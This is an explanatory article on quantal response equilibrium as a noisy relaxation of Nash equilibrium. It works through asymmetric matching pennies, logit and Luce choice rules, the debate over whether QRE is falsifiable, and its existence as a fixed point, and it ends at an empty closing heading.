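# Quantal response equilibrium as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium

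## Nash equilibrium's two assumptions and a game where it misleads

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a solution concept in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A solution concept is a rule for predicting how the players of a game will behave. The best-known one is Nash equilibrium, which John Nash published in 1950 and 1951. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available given the others' plans. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed QRE as a statistical version of Nash equilibrium for players who make mistakes. These players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff, and they have correct beliefs about how often the others make mistakes.

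Nash equilibrium rests on two assumptions, and QRE relaxes only one of them. A two-player game with two actions per player is enough to show what each assumption contributes.

### Actions, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values an outcome; in laboratory experiments they usually stand for money. One example is the asymmetric matching pennies game in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018). Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

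| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Top and Left stand for heads, and Bottom and Right stand for tails. Row wants the two coins to match, and Column wants them to differ. The game is asymmetric because a match on heads pays Row 10, five times as much as a match on tails. Column gets 2 for any mismatch and 1 for any match.

A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, say 0.7 for Top and 0.3 for Bottom. A pure strategy is the special case in which a player chooses one action for certain. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the opponent's actions. If Column plays Left and Right equally often, Row's expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from Top and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 from Bottom. Top is then Row's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given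 Row's beliefs about Column.

A best-responding player ignores how much better the best action is. Suppose Row believes that Column plays Right with probability 0.89. Top is then worth 1.99 and Bottom 1.89, so Row always plays Top, just as when the gap was 4. If the belief rises to 0.91, Top is worth 1.81 and Bottom 1.91, so Row always plays Bottom. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that in Nash equilibrium the size of a payoff difference does not affect the choice, and inferior actions have probability zero.

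### Best response and correct beliefs

Formally, a Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Write p_i for player i's probabilities, p_−i for everyone else's, and u_i for player i's expected payoff. Then for every player i and every alternative p_i′,

u_i(p_i′, p_−i) ≤ u_i(p_i, p_−i).

Beliefs do not appear in this condition, and Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, remark that they played no role in Nash's concept. They are implicit, however, because p_−i represents both what the other players do and what player i expects them to do. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, separate these roles and state Nash equilibrium as two assumptions: players best respond to their beliefs about their opponents' behaviour, and those beliefs are correct. The second assumption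 is often called mutual consistency. It concerns only probabilities, so Row knows the odds of Column's coin but not how it will fall on a given occasion.

A player can satisfy either assumption while violating the other, by responding perfectly to a false belief or poorly to a true one. In matching pennies, assuming that players best respond does not rule out any action. Row can justify Top by expecting Left, Column can justify Left by expecting Bottom, Row can justify Bottom by expecting Right, and Column can justify Right by expecting Top. Every action is therefore a best response to something a rational opponent might do, and we get a definite prediction only by also requiring beliefs to be correct.

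Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, sort the alternatives to Nash equilibrium by the assumption each one drops. Level-k models drop mutual consistency. Level-0 players act at random, and each higher-level player best responds to the belief that others are one level below, which may well be false. QRE drops perfect best response instead, so its players respond noisily but hold correct beliefs about how others play, including the noise in their choices.

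### Solving matching pennies

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table one player would gain by switching actions. It also has no equilibrium in which only one player mixes, because each pure strategy has a single best response. Both players must therefore mix, and a best-responding player is willing to mix only between actions with equal expected payoffs.

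Let r be the probability that Column plays Right. Row's expected payoffs are

- Top: 10(1 − r) + r = 10 − 9r
- Bottom: (1 − r) + 2r = 1 + r

and these are equal when r = 0.9. Let t be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoffs are

- Left: t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − t
- Right: 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t

and these are equal when t = 0.5. The only Nash equilibrium therefore has Row playing Top with probability 0.5 and Column playing Right with probability 0.9.

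Each player's payoffs determine the other player's equilibrium probability, so Row's large payoff of 10 enters only the equation for r. If that payoff is any number X greater than 1, Row is indifferent when r = 1 − 1/X, which gives 0.5 for X = 2, 0.9 for X = 10 and 0.99 for X = 100. Row's own probability of Top stays at 0.5 throughout. If Row played Top even slightly more often to pursue the 10, a Column with correct beliefs would always play Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom. As the prize grows, Column plays Left less often, by just enough to keep Row indifferent. With a prize of 10, the players land on Top and Left only 5% of the time in equilibrium (0.5 × 0.1), and raising the prize from 2 to 10 lifts Row's expected payoff only from 1.5 to 1.9.

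Contrary to this prediction, laboratory subjects in Row's position choose Top more often than Bottom, as Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the difference, because Column only ever receives 1 or 2. As long as Column prefers 2 to 1 and cares about nothing else, Column is indifferent exactly when Row plays Top half the time, whatever value Column attaches to the two amounts. If the payoffs are right, then one of the two assumptions must be wrong.

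Dropping the assumption of perfect best response is immediately appealing here. Whenever Column plays Left noticeably more often than one time in ten, Bottom gives Row a clearly lower expected payoff than Top. If Row makes mistakes less often when they lose more payoff, Row will then play Top more than half the time.

### Random choice before 1995

Psychologists had modelled choosers of this kind for decades. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 modelled experiments in which subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People seldom err when one signal is much stronger, and they come close to guessing as the difference shrinks. One model adds a random shock to each signal's intensity, and the subject reports the signal with the higher sum. Luce's simplest rule has no shocks and sets the probability of choosing each signal equal to its share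 of the two signals' combined intensity. If expected payoffs replace intensities, a player chooses an action worth 3 over an alternative worth 1 three times in four.

In the 1970s Daniel McFadden brought random choice into econometrics, where researchers used it to analyse individual decisions such as a commuter's choice of route. In this work the chooser takes the value of each option as given, whereas in a game the value of an action depends on the other players' choices, which are also random.

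Game theorists also used randomness, to address a difficulty with mixed strategies. At r = 0.9 Row earns 1.9 from either action, so Row's own payoffs give no reason to play Top with probability 0.5 rather than 0.3 or 1. In 1973, John Harsanyi addressed this by adding a small random amount to each player's payoffs that only that player could see. Each player then almost always strictly prefers one action and plays it, but the behaviour looks random to an opponent who cannot see the added amount. As these random amounts shrink towards zero, the frequencies of the actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

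QRE keeps the payoff disturbances but does not shrink them. In *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996), McKelvey and Palfrey demonstrated an equivalence between QRE and games with privately perturbed payoffs. This makes the phrase "relaxing best response" a little ambiguous. If the disturbances are errors of perception or calculation, players fail to maximise. If they are real tastes that the analyst cannot observe, which Goeree and colleagues describe as the more common view in economics applications, players maximise perfectly, but their payoffs differ from those in the table. Under both interpretations, players' choices are noisy best responses when measured against the payoffs in the table.

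Robert Rosenthal (1989) first dropped the best-response assumption outright, in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*. He required only that the probability of an action never fall as its expected payoff rises, and worked with a version in which the probability increases linearly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) developed this into a general framework that allows a wide family of statistical choice models, including the logit rule. They assumed that players expect one another to choose in the same noisy way, and proved that an equilibrium always exists. They also fitted the model to data from several experiments, which made QRE a tool for experimenters from the start.

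### Lasting errors and vanishing trembles

Game theorists had earlier used mistakes for a different purpose. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of them implausible, and Reinhard Selten in 1975 and Roger Myerson in 1978 used small errors, called trembles, to rule out the implausible ones. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate the method with a game of Selten's between a firm that may enter a market and the incumbent already there. If the entrant stays out, both firms get 2. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the entrant gets 3 and the incumbent 1, and if the incumbent fights, both get 0. Entering and acquiescing is a Nash equilibrium. Staying out and fighting is also one, because planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if the entrant stays out.

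If the entrant comes in by accident with some tiny probability ε, acquiescing has an expected payoff ε higher than fighting. Fighting is then no longer a best response, so Selten's criterion, trembling-hand perfection, discards the equilibrium that relies on it. The criterion then takes ε to zero, which leaves an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which nobody errs.

In QRE, errors do not vanish, and they can be large. An incumbent who faces a 1% chance of entry loses only 0.01 on average by planning to fight. Selten's incumbent always avoids even that loss, but a quantal responder would plan to fight nearly half the time, unless extraordinarily sensitive to payoffs, because the loss is so small. An entrant who expects a fight half the time gets 1.5 on average from entering, less than the 2 from staying out. Errors this large can therefore reverse a clear preference, whereas vanishing trembles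 can only break ties.

As in QRE, mistakes in Myerson's version are less likely the more payoff they lose, and he makes a larger loss infinitely less likely than a smaller one. But his trembles vanish in the limit, as Selten's do. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, which already gives every action a positive probability, so there is nothing to eliminate and the prediction for Top remains 0.5.

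Errors that persist but don't depend on payoffs do not improve the prediction either. In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey used errors of this kind to analyse an experiment, according to a 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues. Suppose that in matching pennies accidents force every action to occur at least 5% of the time, regardless of payoffs, and that the players otherwise best respond with correct beliefs. Row and Column can still reach overall probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 by adjusting their deliberate choices, and the same two indifference conditions still require those probabilities. The prediction for Row changes only if the frequency of mistakes depends on how much they reduce the player's payoff.

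## How noisy best responses turn payoffs into probabilities

QRE adds a random amount, called a payoff disturbance, to each action's expected payoff before the player compares the actions. These disturbances are often large enough to overturn a payoff gap of 0.1 but rarely large enough to overturn a gap of 4, so mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. The payoffs and the distribution of the disturbances determine the probability of each action.

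### From a disturbance to a probability

Write v_1, …, v_K for the expected payoffs of a player's K actions. In equilibrium these payoffs have to reflect how the other players really act, but for now take them as given. Each action j receives a disturbance ε_j with mean zero, and the player chooses the action with the highest total

v_j + ε_j / λ.

The precision λ determines how much the disturbances affect choices. They have little effect when λ is large, but far outweigh the payoffs when λ is close to zero.

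Once the disturbances are drawn, nothing about the choice is random, because the player simply takes the highest total. An observer who cannot see the draws has to average over them. Some combinations of draws put action 1 on top, others put action 2 on top, and so on. The probability of action j is the total probability of the combinations that put it on top:

P_j = ∫ f(ε) dε, over all draws ε for which action j has the highest total,

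where f is the joint density of the disturbances. A rule that turns expected payoffs into probabilities in this way is a quantal response function.

With two actions the integral reduces to something simpler. Action 1 wins when v_1 + ε_1/λ exceeds v_2 + ε_2/λ, which is the same as ε_2 − ε_1 < λ(v_1 − v_2). Let F(x) be the probability that the difference ε_2 − ε_1 falls below x. Then

P_1 = F(λ(v_1 − v_2)).

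The shape of F determines how the player's choice probabilities change with the difference in payoffs. If the difference between the disturbances is uniformly distributed around zero, F is a straight line between 0 and 1, which gives the linear rule that Rosenthal used. If the two disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), neither is more likely to be larger, so F(0) is one half and a player facing equal payoffs chooses each action half the time.

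### Logit and probit

Most applications use the extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Write Δ for the payoff gap v_1 − v_2, and suppose that action 1's draw is x. Action 1 then wins if action 2's draw is below x + λΔ, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−x−λΔ)). Averaging over x, whose density is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

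P_1 = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) (1 + e^(−λΔ))) dx.

Substituting y = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−y(1 + e^(−λΔ))) for y from zero to infinity, so

P_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)).

This is the logit rule. With K actions, each rival contributes one more factor to the integral, and the same substitution gives

P_j = exp(λv_j) / (exp(λv_1) + … + exp(λv_K)).

An extreme-value draw has a mean of about 0.58 rather than zero, but this adds the same amount to every action's expected payoff, so it cancels when actions are compared. One can also derive the logit rule without any disturbances, by assuming that processing information reduces a player's payoff.

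Normal disturbances give the probit rule instead. The difference between two independent normal draws is normal, so with disturbances of variance 1 the probability of action 1 is Φ(λΔ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With three or more actions the probit integral has no simple formula, so researchers compute it numerically.

Logit and probit give similar choice probabilities when payoff gaps are moderate. With a gap of 1, λ = 1 for logit, and normal disturbances scaled to have the same variance as the extreme-value ones, the better action has a probability of 0.73 under logit and 0.71 under probit. The two rules differ much more in how often they predict large mistakes. At a gap of 10, a logit player errs about once in 22,000 choices, and a probit player about once in 57 million.

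### Row's choice at several precisions

In the matching pennies game with the prize of 10, Top is worth 9 − 10r more to Row than Bottom, where r is the probability that Column plays Right. This gap equals 4 when r is 0.5, 1 when r is 0.8, and 0.1 when r is 0.89. The logit rule gives Row these probabilities of Top:

| λ | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
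| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.881 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 1.000 |

A best-responding Row would play Top with probability 1 in all three columns. A logit Row comes close to that when the gap is large or λ is high. Several entries appear twice because the probabilities depend only on the product of λ and the gap, so a player with λ = 10 and a gap of 0.1 plays Top with the same probability as a player with λ = 1 and a gap of 1.

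Logit choice also removes the jump at r = 0.9, where a best-responding Row switches from Top to Bottom. When r rises from 0.89 to 0.91, a logit Row with λ = 1 only lowers its probability of playing Top from 0.525 to 0.475.

### Adding to payoffs and multiplying them

Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the player's choice probabilities under logit, because they depend only on payoff differences. The same holds for any rule derived by adding random disturbances to payoffs, provided that the distribution of the disturbances stays the same. This is convenient because adding a constant does not change a game's Nash equilibria either.

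Multiplying payoffs does change the choice probabilities. Doubling them doubles every payoff gap, which has the same effect as doubling λ, since exp(λ × 2v) equals exp(2λ × v). A value of λ therefore means little without the unit of payoff. A player with λ = 1 when payoffs are in dollars has λ = 0.01 when the same payoffs are in cents. If λ stays fixed while the actual stakes rise a hundredfold, logit predicts that mistakes almost disappear.

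That prediction is doubtful. Goeree and colleagues remarked in 2005 that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. One way to let errors grow with the stakes is to multiply payoffs by the disturbances instead of adding them. Suppose the player compares v_j^λ × η_j, where η_j is a positive random factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into λ log v_j + log η_j. If log η_j has the extreme-value distribution, the logit formula applies with log v_j in place of v_j, and the result is the Luce power rule:

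P_j = v_j^λ / (v_1^λ + … + v_K^λ).

At λ = 1 this is Luce's original rule, in which each option's probability is its share of the total. Doubling all payoffs multiplies every term by 2^λ, which cancels, so the rule ignores scale. It does not ignore added constants. With λ = 1 in both rules, the probability of Top is:

| Payoffs from Top and Bottom | Logit | Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 and 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
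| 5.6 and 3.6 (doubled) | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 102.8 and 101.8 (100 added) | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The Luce rule also needs positive payoffs, and adding a large constant does not solve this because it changes the predictions. The rule can still fit better when stakes vary widely. In 2002, Susan Laury and Charles Holt ran choice experiments with payoffs ranging from several dollars to several hundred. Goeree and colleagues report that choices were no less variable at the high stakes, so a power rule described them better.

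### Unrestricted disturbances can fit any behaviour

The general definition of QRE does not require i.i.d. disturbances, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Suppose an experimenter gives Row a second button that also plays Top. If r is 0.89 and λ is 1, the logit probability of Top rises from 0.525 to 0.689, even though the second button does nothing new. Each button has its own independent disturbance, so Top now has two chances of a high draw. Giving both buttons the same disturbance would be more natural. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention this kind of concern about similar actions and add that larger payoffs may well come with more variable disturbances.

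Haile and colleagues proved, however, that if researchers relax the assumption and choose the disturbances freely, QRE can fit any behaviour in any one normal-form game (a game in which the players choose simultaneously, as in matching pennies), so long as every action has some chance of being played. For any such set of probabilities for all the players, there are mean-zero disturbances that make exactly those probabilities a QRE. This remains true if the disturbances must be independent across a player's actions, or if they must have identical distributions but may be correlated.

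Suppose a player has two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 2. In a construction used by Goeree and colleagues, the better action has no disturbance, so its total is always 2. The worse action's disturbance is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise. Its mean is 2p − 2p = 0, as the definition requires. The worse action's total is 3 with probability p and below 1 otherwise, so the player chooses it with probability p, however high p is. For p = 0.9, the disturbance is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1.

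Here the disturbances are independent but have different distributions. Correlated disturbances can have the same effect even when their distributions are identical. Suppose the better action's disturbance is uniform between −10 and 10, and the worse action's disturbance is the same draw plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 10. Both disturbances are then uniform between −10 and 10, but the worse action's is higher by 2 in 90% of cases, which is enough to overcome the payoff gap of 1.

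The construction extends to more actions. To produce probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, give action 1 a positive disturbance half the time and action 2 a positive disturbance 60% of the time, independently. Choose the sizes so that action 1 wins whenever its draw is positive, action 2 wins when its draw is positive and action 1's is negative, and action 3 wins when both are negative. These events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. (Haile and colleagues show that one can replace the two-point disturbances with smooth ones and still match the probabilities exactly.)

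Requiring players to have correct beliefs adds no further restriction. Once we know how often everyone plays each action, we can calculate each action's expected payoff and tailor each player's disturbances to those payoffs separately. Suppose that Column plays Right half the time and Row plays Top only 10% of the time, although Top has an expected payoff of 5.5 and Bottom 1.5. Suitable disturbances make this a QRE as well.

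A good fit in a single game is therefore uninformative unless the researcher restricts the disturbances in advance, since all of the model's predictive content comes from those restrictions. Repeating the same game does not solve this problem.

### Regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft of this result in 2005. Rather than argue about disturbances, they proposed to restrict the quantal response function itself, by four axioms:

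- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the other actions' payoffs stay the same, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

They call an equilibrium of such functions a regular QRE. In a single game, monotonicity is the main restriction, because it rules out a player who usually picks the worse of two actions. Responsiveness restricts how choices change when payoffs change. In matching pennies, the axioms alone imply that Row plays Top more often as Row's payoff from Top and Left grows, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's play. The Luce rule is regular when payoffs are positive, although additive disturbances with a fixed distribution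 cannot produce it.

I.i.d. disturbances guarantee monotonicity, and so does the weaker condition of interchangeability, which says that swapping the disturbances between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The worse of two actions can be chosen only if its disturbance exceeds the better action's by more than the payoff gap. Swapping the two disturbances in such a draw makes the better action beat the worse one by an even wider margin, and the swapped draw is just as likely as the original. Every draw in which the worse action wins therefore has an equally likely counterpart in which the better action wins. In the example with payoffs of 1 and 2, this means the player cannot choose the worse action more than half the time.

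It does not take contrived disturbances to break monotonicity once there are three actions. In another of Goeree and colleagues' examples, the payoffs are 1, 2 and 3 and the disturbances are independent and normal, with a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two. The middle action almost never wins, because the best action's total is nearly always higher. The worst action wins about 26% of the time, thanks to its occasional large draws. (Their working paper puts this figure near one half, which is too high, but the ranking is still out of order.)

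Violating monotonicity isn't always a sign of irrationality either. If the two buttons for Top share one disturbance, Row still plays Top with total probability 0.525, as before, but uses each button with probability of only 0.262. Row plays Bottom, the worse action, with probability 0.475, which is more often than it uses either button for Top. Monotonicity is a reasonable axiom for abstract games in which the actions are clearly distinct, but it is less reasonable when some actions are near-duplicates.

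### How much the axioms exclude

The share of possible outcomes that regular QRE allows is a measure of how restrictive it is. If the other players' behavior is held fixed, a player's K actions can be ranked by expected payoff, apart from ties. The player's K probabilities could be in any of K! orders (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1), and by symmetry each order covers an equal share of the possible mixed strategies. Monotonicity allows only the order that matches the payoff ranking, so at most 1/K! of the outcomes are allowed. That is one half for two actions, one sixth for three, and 1/120 for five. Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, use this factorial decline to answer the charge that QRE is unfalsifiable.

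The other players' rankings usually narrow the set further. In matching pennies, Row must play Top at least half the time if r is below 0.9, and Column must play Right at least half the time if Row plays Top at least half the time. No outcome with r above 0.9 satisfies both players' conditions. The remaining outcomes form a rectangle, with the probability of Top between 0.5 and 1 and the probability of Right between 0.5 and 0.9, which covers 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all outcomes. If the prize falls from 10 to 10/9, Row is indifferent at r = 0.1 and the rectangle moves to the opposite side, with Top between 0 and 0.5 and Right between 0.1 and 0.5. The two rectangles touch only at the point where both players choose evenly, so data from both versions of the game provide a much stricter test than data from one.

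Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, derive a tighter bound for any one combination of rankings. If each player's probabilities must follow a particular order, the allowed share of outcomes is at most the product of the players' separate bounds, or 1/4 when two players have two actions each. But a game can allow several combinations. In one of their coordination games, action A always pays 2, while B pays 4 if the other player also chooses B and 1 otherwise. Regular QRE allows both players to favour B, which covers 1/4 of the outcomes, or both to play A at least two thirds of the time, which covers another 1/9. The total is about 36%, more than the bound for a single combination but below one half.

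Even if monotonicity allows only a small share of outcomes, it may not be a demanding test. Most theories predict that people usually avoid bad actions, so the outcomes it excludes may be ones that nobody expected. Haile and colleagues make a related point about logit, using a game with three actions per player from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper. Above a certain λ, logit QRE assigns almost no probability to one of each player's actions. Varying λ can then split the remaining probability between the other two in almost any way, as long as the Nash equilibrium action is at least as likely as the other. Monotonicity already requires that, so the exact logit formula adds very little in this game.

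### What each side concedes

The two groups agree on the mathematics. Haile and colleagues say that their theorem is not a criticism of QRE as a concept. They accept that the four axioms have testable implications, and that the logit rule can be very restrictive when players have more than two actions. Goeree and colleagues accept that QRE with arbitrary disturbances can match the overall frequencies in any data set, and point out that the same is true of the random choice models economists use for individual decisions. They also concede that some plausible disturbances violate monotonicity, though they knew of no systematic evidence that people behave that way.

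They disagree about how much this matters. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant because practically all applications assume i.i.d. disturbances. This seems too strong. They note in the same primer that QRE can explain any cooperation rate below one half in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating, and they grant that this is not much content for a single treatment. Free parameters also weaken the test. In matching pennies, a logit model with a separate λ for each player can reach every point inside the 20% rectangle. For example, Top has probability 0.7 and Right has probability 0.8 when Row's λ is 0.85 and Column's is 3.47. With one λ for both players, the possible outcomes lie on a curve.

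Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across games while holding the distribution of disturbances fixed. If a change in the game raises one action's expected payoff and leaves the player's other expected payoffs alone, the player should choose that action more often. Removing one of a player's actions should not make any remaining action less likely, provided the other players' behaviour stays the same. Neither test depends on logit. The first assumes that disturbances stay the same size when payoffs change, an assumption the Luce rule violates. The second needs only the weaker assumption that removing an action does not change the distribution of the remaining actions' disturbances.

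In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) used laboratory data from a series of matching pennies games to check inequalities that choice probabilities must satisfy across games under QRE. The test does not assume a particular distribution for the payoff disturbances. They rejected QRE for the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the individual subjects, which may be partly because they had less data on each person. The pooled result shows that QRE can fail a test even without a distributional assumption. Testing whether a single λ fits several games is more demanding.

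### Why use logit in particular?

The theorem of Haile and colleagues does not apply to regular QRE, but Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, observe that regular QRE makes weak predictions in many games and that researchers rarely apply it. They also call the logit formula somewhat arbitrary. As a compromise, they add three conditions to the four axioms: players with the same number of actions respond to payoffs in the same way, responses depend only on payoff differences, and the names of the actions have no effect. All models with disturbances that are i.i.d. across players and actions satisfy these conditions, including logit with a common λ. In their examples, the extra conditions cut the allowed set by more than half.

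Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, give a reason to prefer the logit form. They consider people who play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. A solution concept permits bracketing if predictions for the separate games, played independently, also form a valid prediction for the combined game. They prove that this condition, together with a form of monotonicity in expected payoffs, characterises Nash equilibrium and logit QRE.

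Under logit, playing an unrelated game at the same time does not change the choice probabilities in the first game. Payoffs from the two games add, the probabilities of independent choices multiply, and the exponential function turns sums into products, since exp(λ(a + b)) = exp(λa) × exp(λb). The Luce rule lacks this property. Suppose λ = 1 and Row's payoffs are 2.8 from Top and 1.8 from the other action. The Luce rule gives Top a probability of 0.61, and logit gives it 0.73. If Row also plays a second, unrelated copy of the game, the four combinations of actions have total payoffs of 5.6, 4.6, 4.6 and 3.6. When the rules are applied to these totals, the probability of Top in the first game drops to 0.55 under the Luce rule and stays at 0.73 under logit.

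This will not persuade anyone who thinks people are more careless when they have several things to decide. The result also depends on players caring only about expected payoffs. When Sandomirskiy and colleagues require only that players favour an action whose whole distribution of payoffs is better, other solution concepts qualify, including one in which players respond to a weighted average of an action's lowest, highest and expected payoffs.

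## Mutually consistent beliefs and the equilibrium they produce

The quantal response function takes expected payoffs as given. But in a game, an action's expected payoff depends on how likely the other players are to choose each of their actions, and those players respond noisily too. QRE resolves this circularity by assuming that beliefs are mutually consistent, meaning that the probabilities players use to compute expected payoffs equal the probabilities their noisy responses produce.

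In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues illustrate the condition with two players who each choose between two locations. Location 1 gets congested, so its payoff is V − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there. Location 2 always has a payoff of 0.5. Suppose V is 5/3 and both players choose in proportion to payoffs, as in Luce's original rule. If they expect p = 0.5, location 1 is worth 1.17 and they choose it with probability 0.7, so their expectations are wrong. If they expect p = 2/3, location 1 is worth 1, twice as much as location 2, and they choose it with probability 2/3, as expected. No other value of p makes their expectations correct.

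### QRE as a fixed point

Let p be a list of every player's choice probabilities, and let v_i(p) be player i's expected payoffs when the others choose according to p. P_ij is the quantal response function, which gives the probability that player i chooses action j. A QRE is a list p* such that, for every player i and every action j,

p*_ij = P_ij(v_i(p*)).

Under logit this becomes

p*_ij = exp(λv_ij(p*)) / (exp(λv_i1(p*)) + … + exp(λv_iK(p*))).

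Since p* appears on both sides, the formula is a condition that p* must satisfy, not an explicit solution. The point p* is a fixed point of the map, meaning the map sends p* to itself.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has a QRE. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) The steps are:

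1. Take the set of all possible lists p. In matching pennies this is the square of all pairs (t, r), including its edges. In general, each player's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the average of two such lists is another one, so the set is closed, bounded and convex.
2. Define a map on this set. Start from any p, compute the expected payoffs, and apply the quantal response functions. The result is again a list of choice probabilities.
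3. Check that the map is continuous. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they change smoothly with p. Choice probabilities in turn change continuously with expected payoffs, because the disturbances have a density.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, the map leaves some list unchanged, and that list is a QRE.

The third step fails for best responses because a best-responding Row jumps from Top to Bottom at r = 0.9. To prove that Nash equilibria exist, Nash had to use a theorem that allows such jumps or construct a different, continuous map.

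Brouwer's theorem does not rule out several fixed points. In a coordination game from the primer, two players each choose high or low effort. High effort lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 but adds 1 if the other player also chooses it. If each player chooses high effort with probability p, the expected payoff gap in favour of high effort is p − 0.4. With λ = 10, the equation p = 1/(1 + exp(−10(p − 0.4))) has three solutions, at about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997. Mutual consistency does not determine which of the three to expect. This problem does not arise in some classes of games. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, proves that the logit QRE is unique in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions, even though such games can have several Nash equilibria.

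### Matching pennies at λ = 1

In the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, Top is worth 9 − 10r more to Row than Bottom, and Right is worth 2t − 1 more to Column than Left. A logit QRE with a common λ therefore solves

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(9 − 10r)))

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2t − 1))).

At λ = 1 the solution is t ≈ 0.894 and r ≈ 0.687. To check this, suppose Column expects Top with probability 0.894. Right is then worth 1.89 and Left 1.11, and the gap of 0.79 leads Column to play Right with probability 0.687. If Row expects that, Top is worth 3.82 and Bottom 1.69, and the gap of 2.13 leads Row to play Top with probability 0.894.

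There is no other solution. If we substitute the second equation into the first, the right-hand side falls steadily from 0.998 to 0.844 as t rises from 0 to 1, so it equals t exactly once.

The QRE is a long way from the Nash equilibrium of t = 0.5 and r = 0.9, and the difference is more than random scatter around the Nash point. Consider what happens if we make only one player noisy, with λ = 1, and let the other best respond:

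| Who responds noisily | Probability of Top | Probability of Right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Row only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Column only | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.894 | 0.687 |

Row favours Top in this QRE because Column is noisy, and Row's own noise only moderates that preference. Row's noise has no effect on its own, because a best-responding Column still plays Right with probability 0.9. Row's two actions then have equal expected payoffs, so a logit Row chooses each half the time. When only Column is noisy, Row always plays Top. The payoff gap between Right and Left never exceeds 1, however often Row plays Top, so a Column with λ = 1 plays Right at most 73.1% of the time, and Row prefers Bottom only if that figure is above 90%. When both players are noisy, Row's mistakes reduce the probability of Top to 0.894, which makes Right a little less attractive to Column.

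Both players' average payoffs, calculated from the table, are higher than in Nash equilibrium. Row's rises from 1.9 to 3.59 because Column plays Left far more often, and Column's rises from 1.5 to 1.65 because Row is more predictable.

These effects can accumulate when there are more actions. In the primer's example, two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, while the other firm has to match that price and sells only 0.8 units. Undercutting is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. But when a rival sometimes sets a high price by mistake, a firm loses less by pricing high itself, and this encourages the rival to price higher still. Using a λ estimated from a different experiment, Goeree and colleagues calculate an average QRE price of 128. Firms that picked prices at random would average only 110, so no mixture of Nash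 play and random play could produce the QRE average.

### Does learning lead to correct beliefs?

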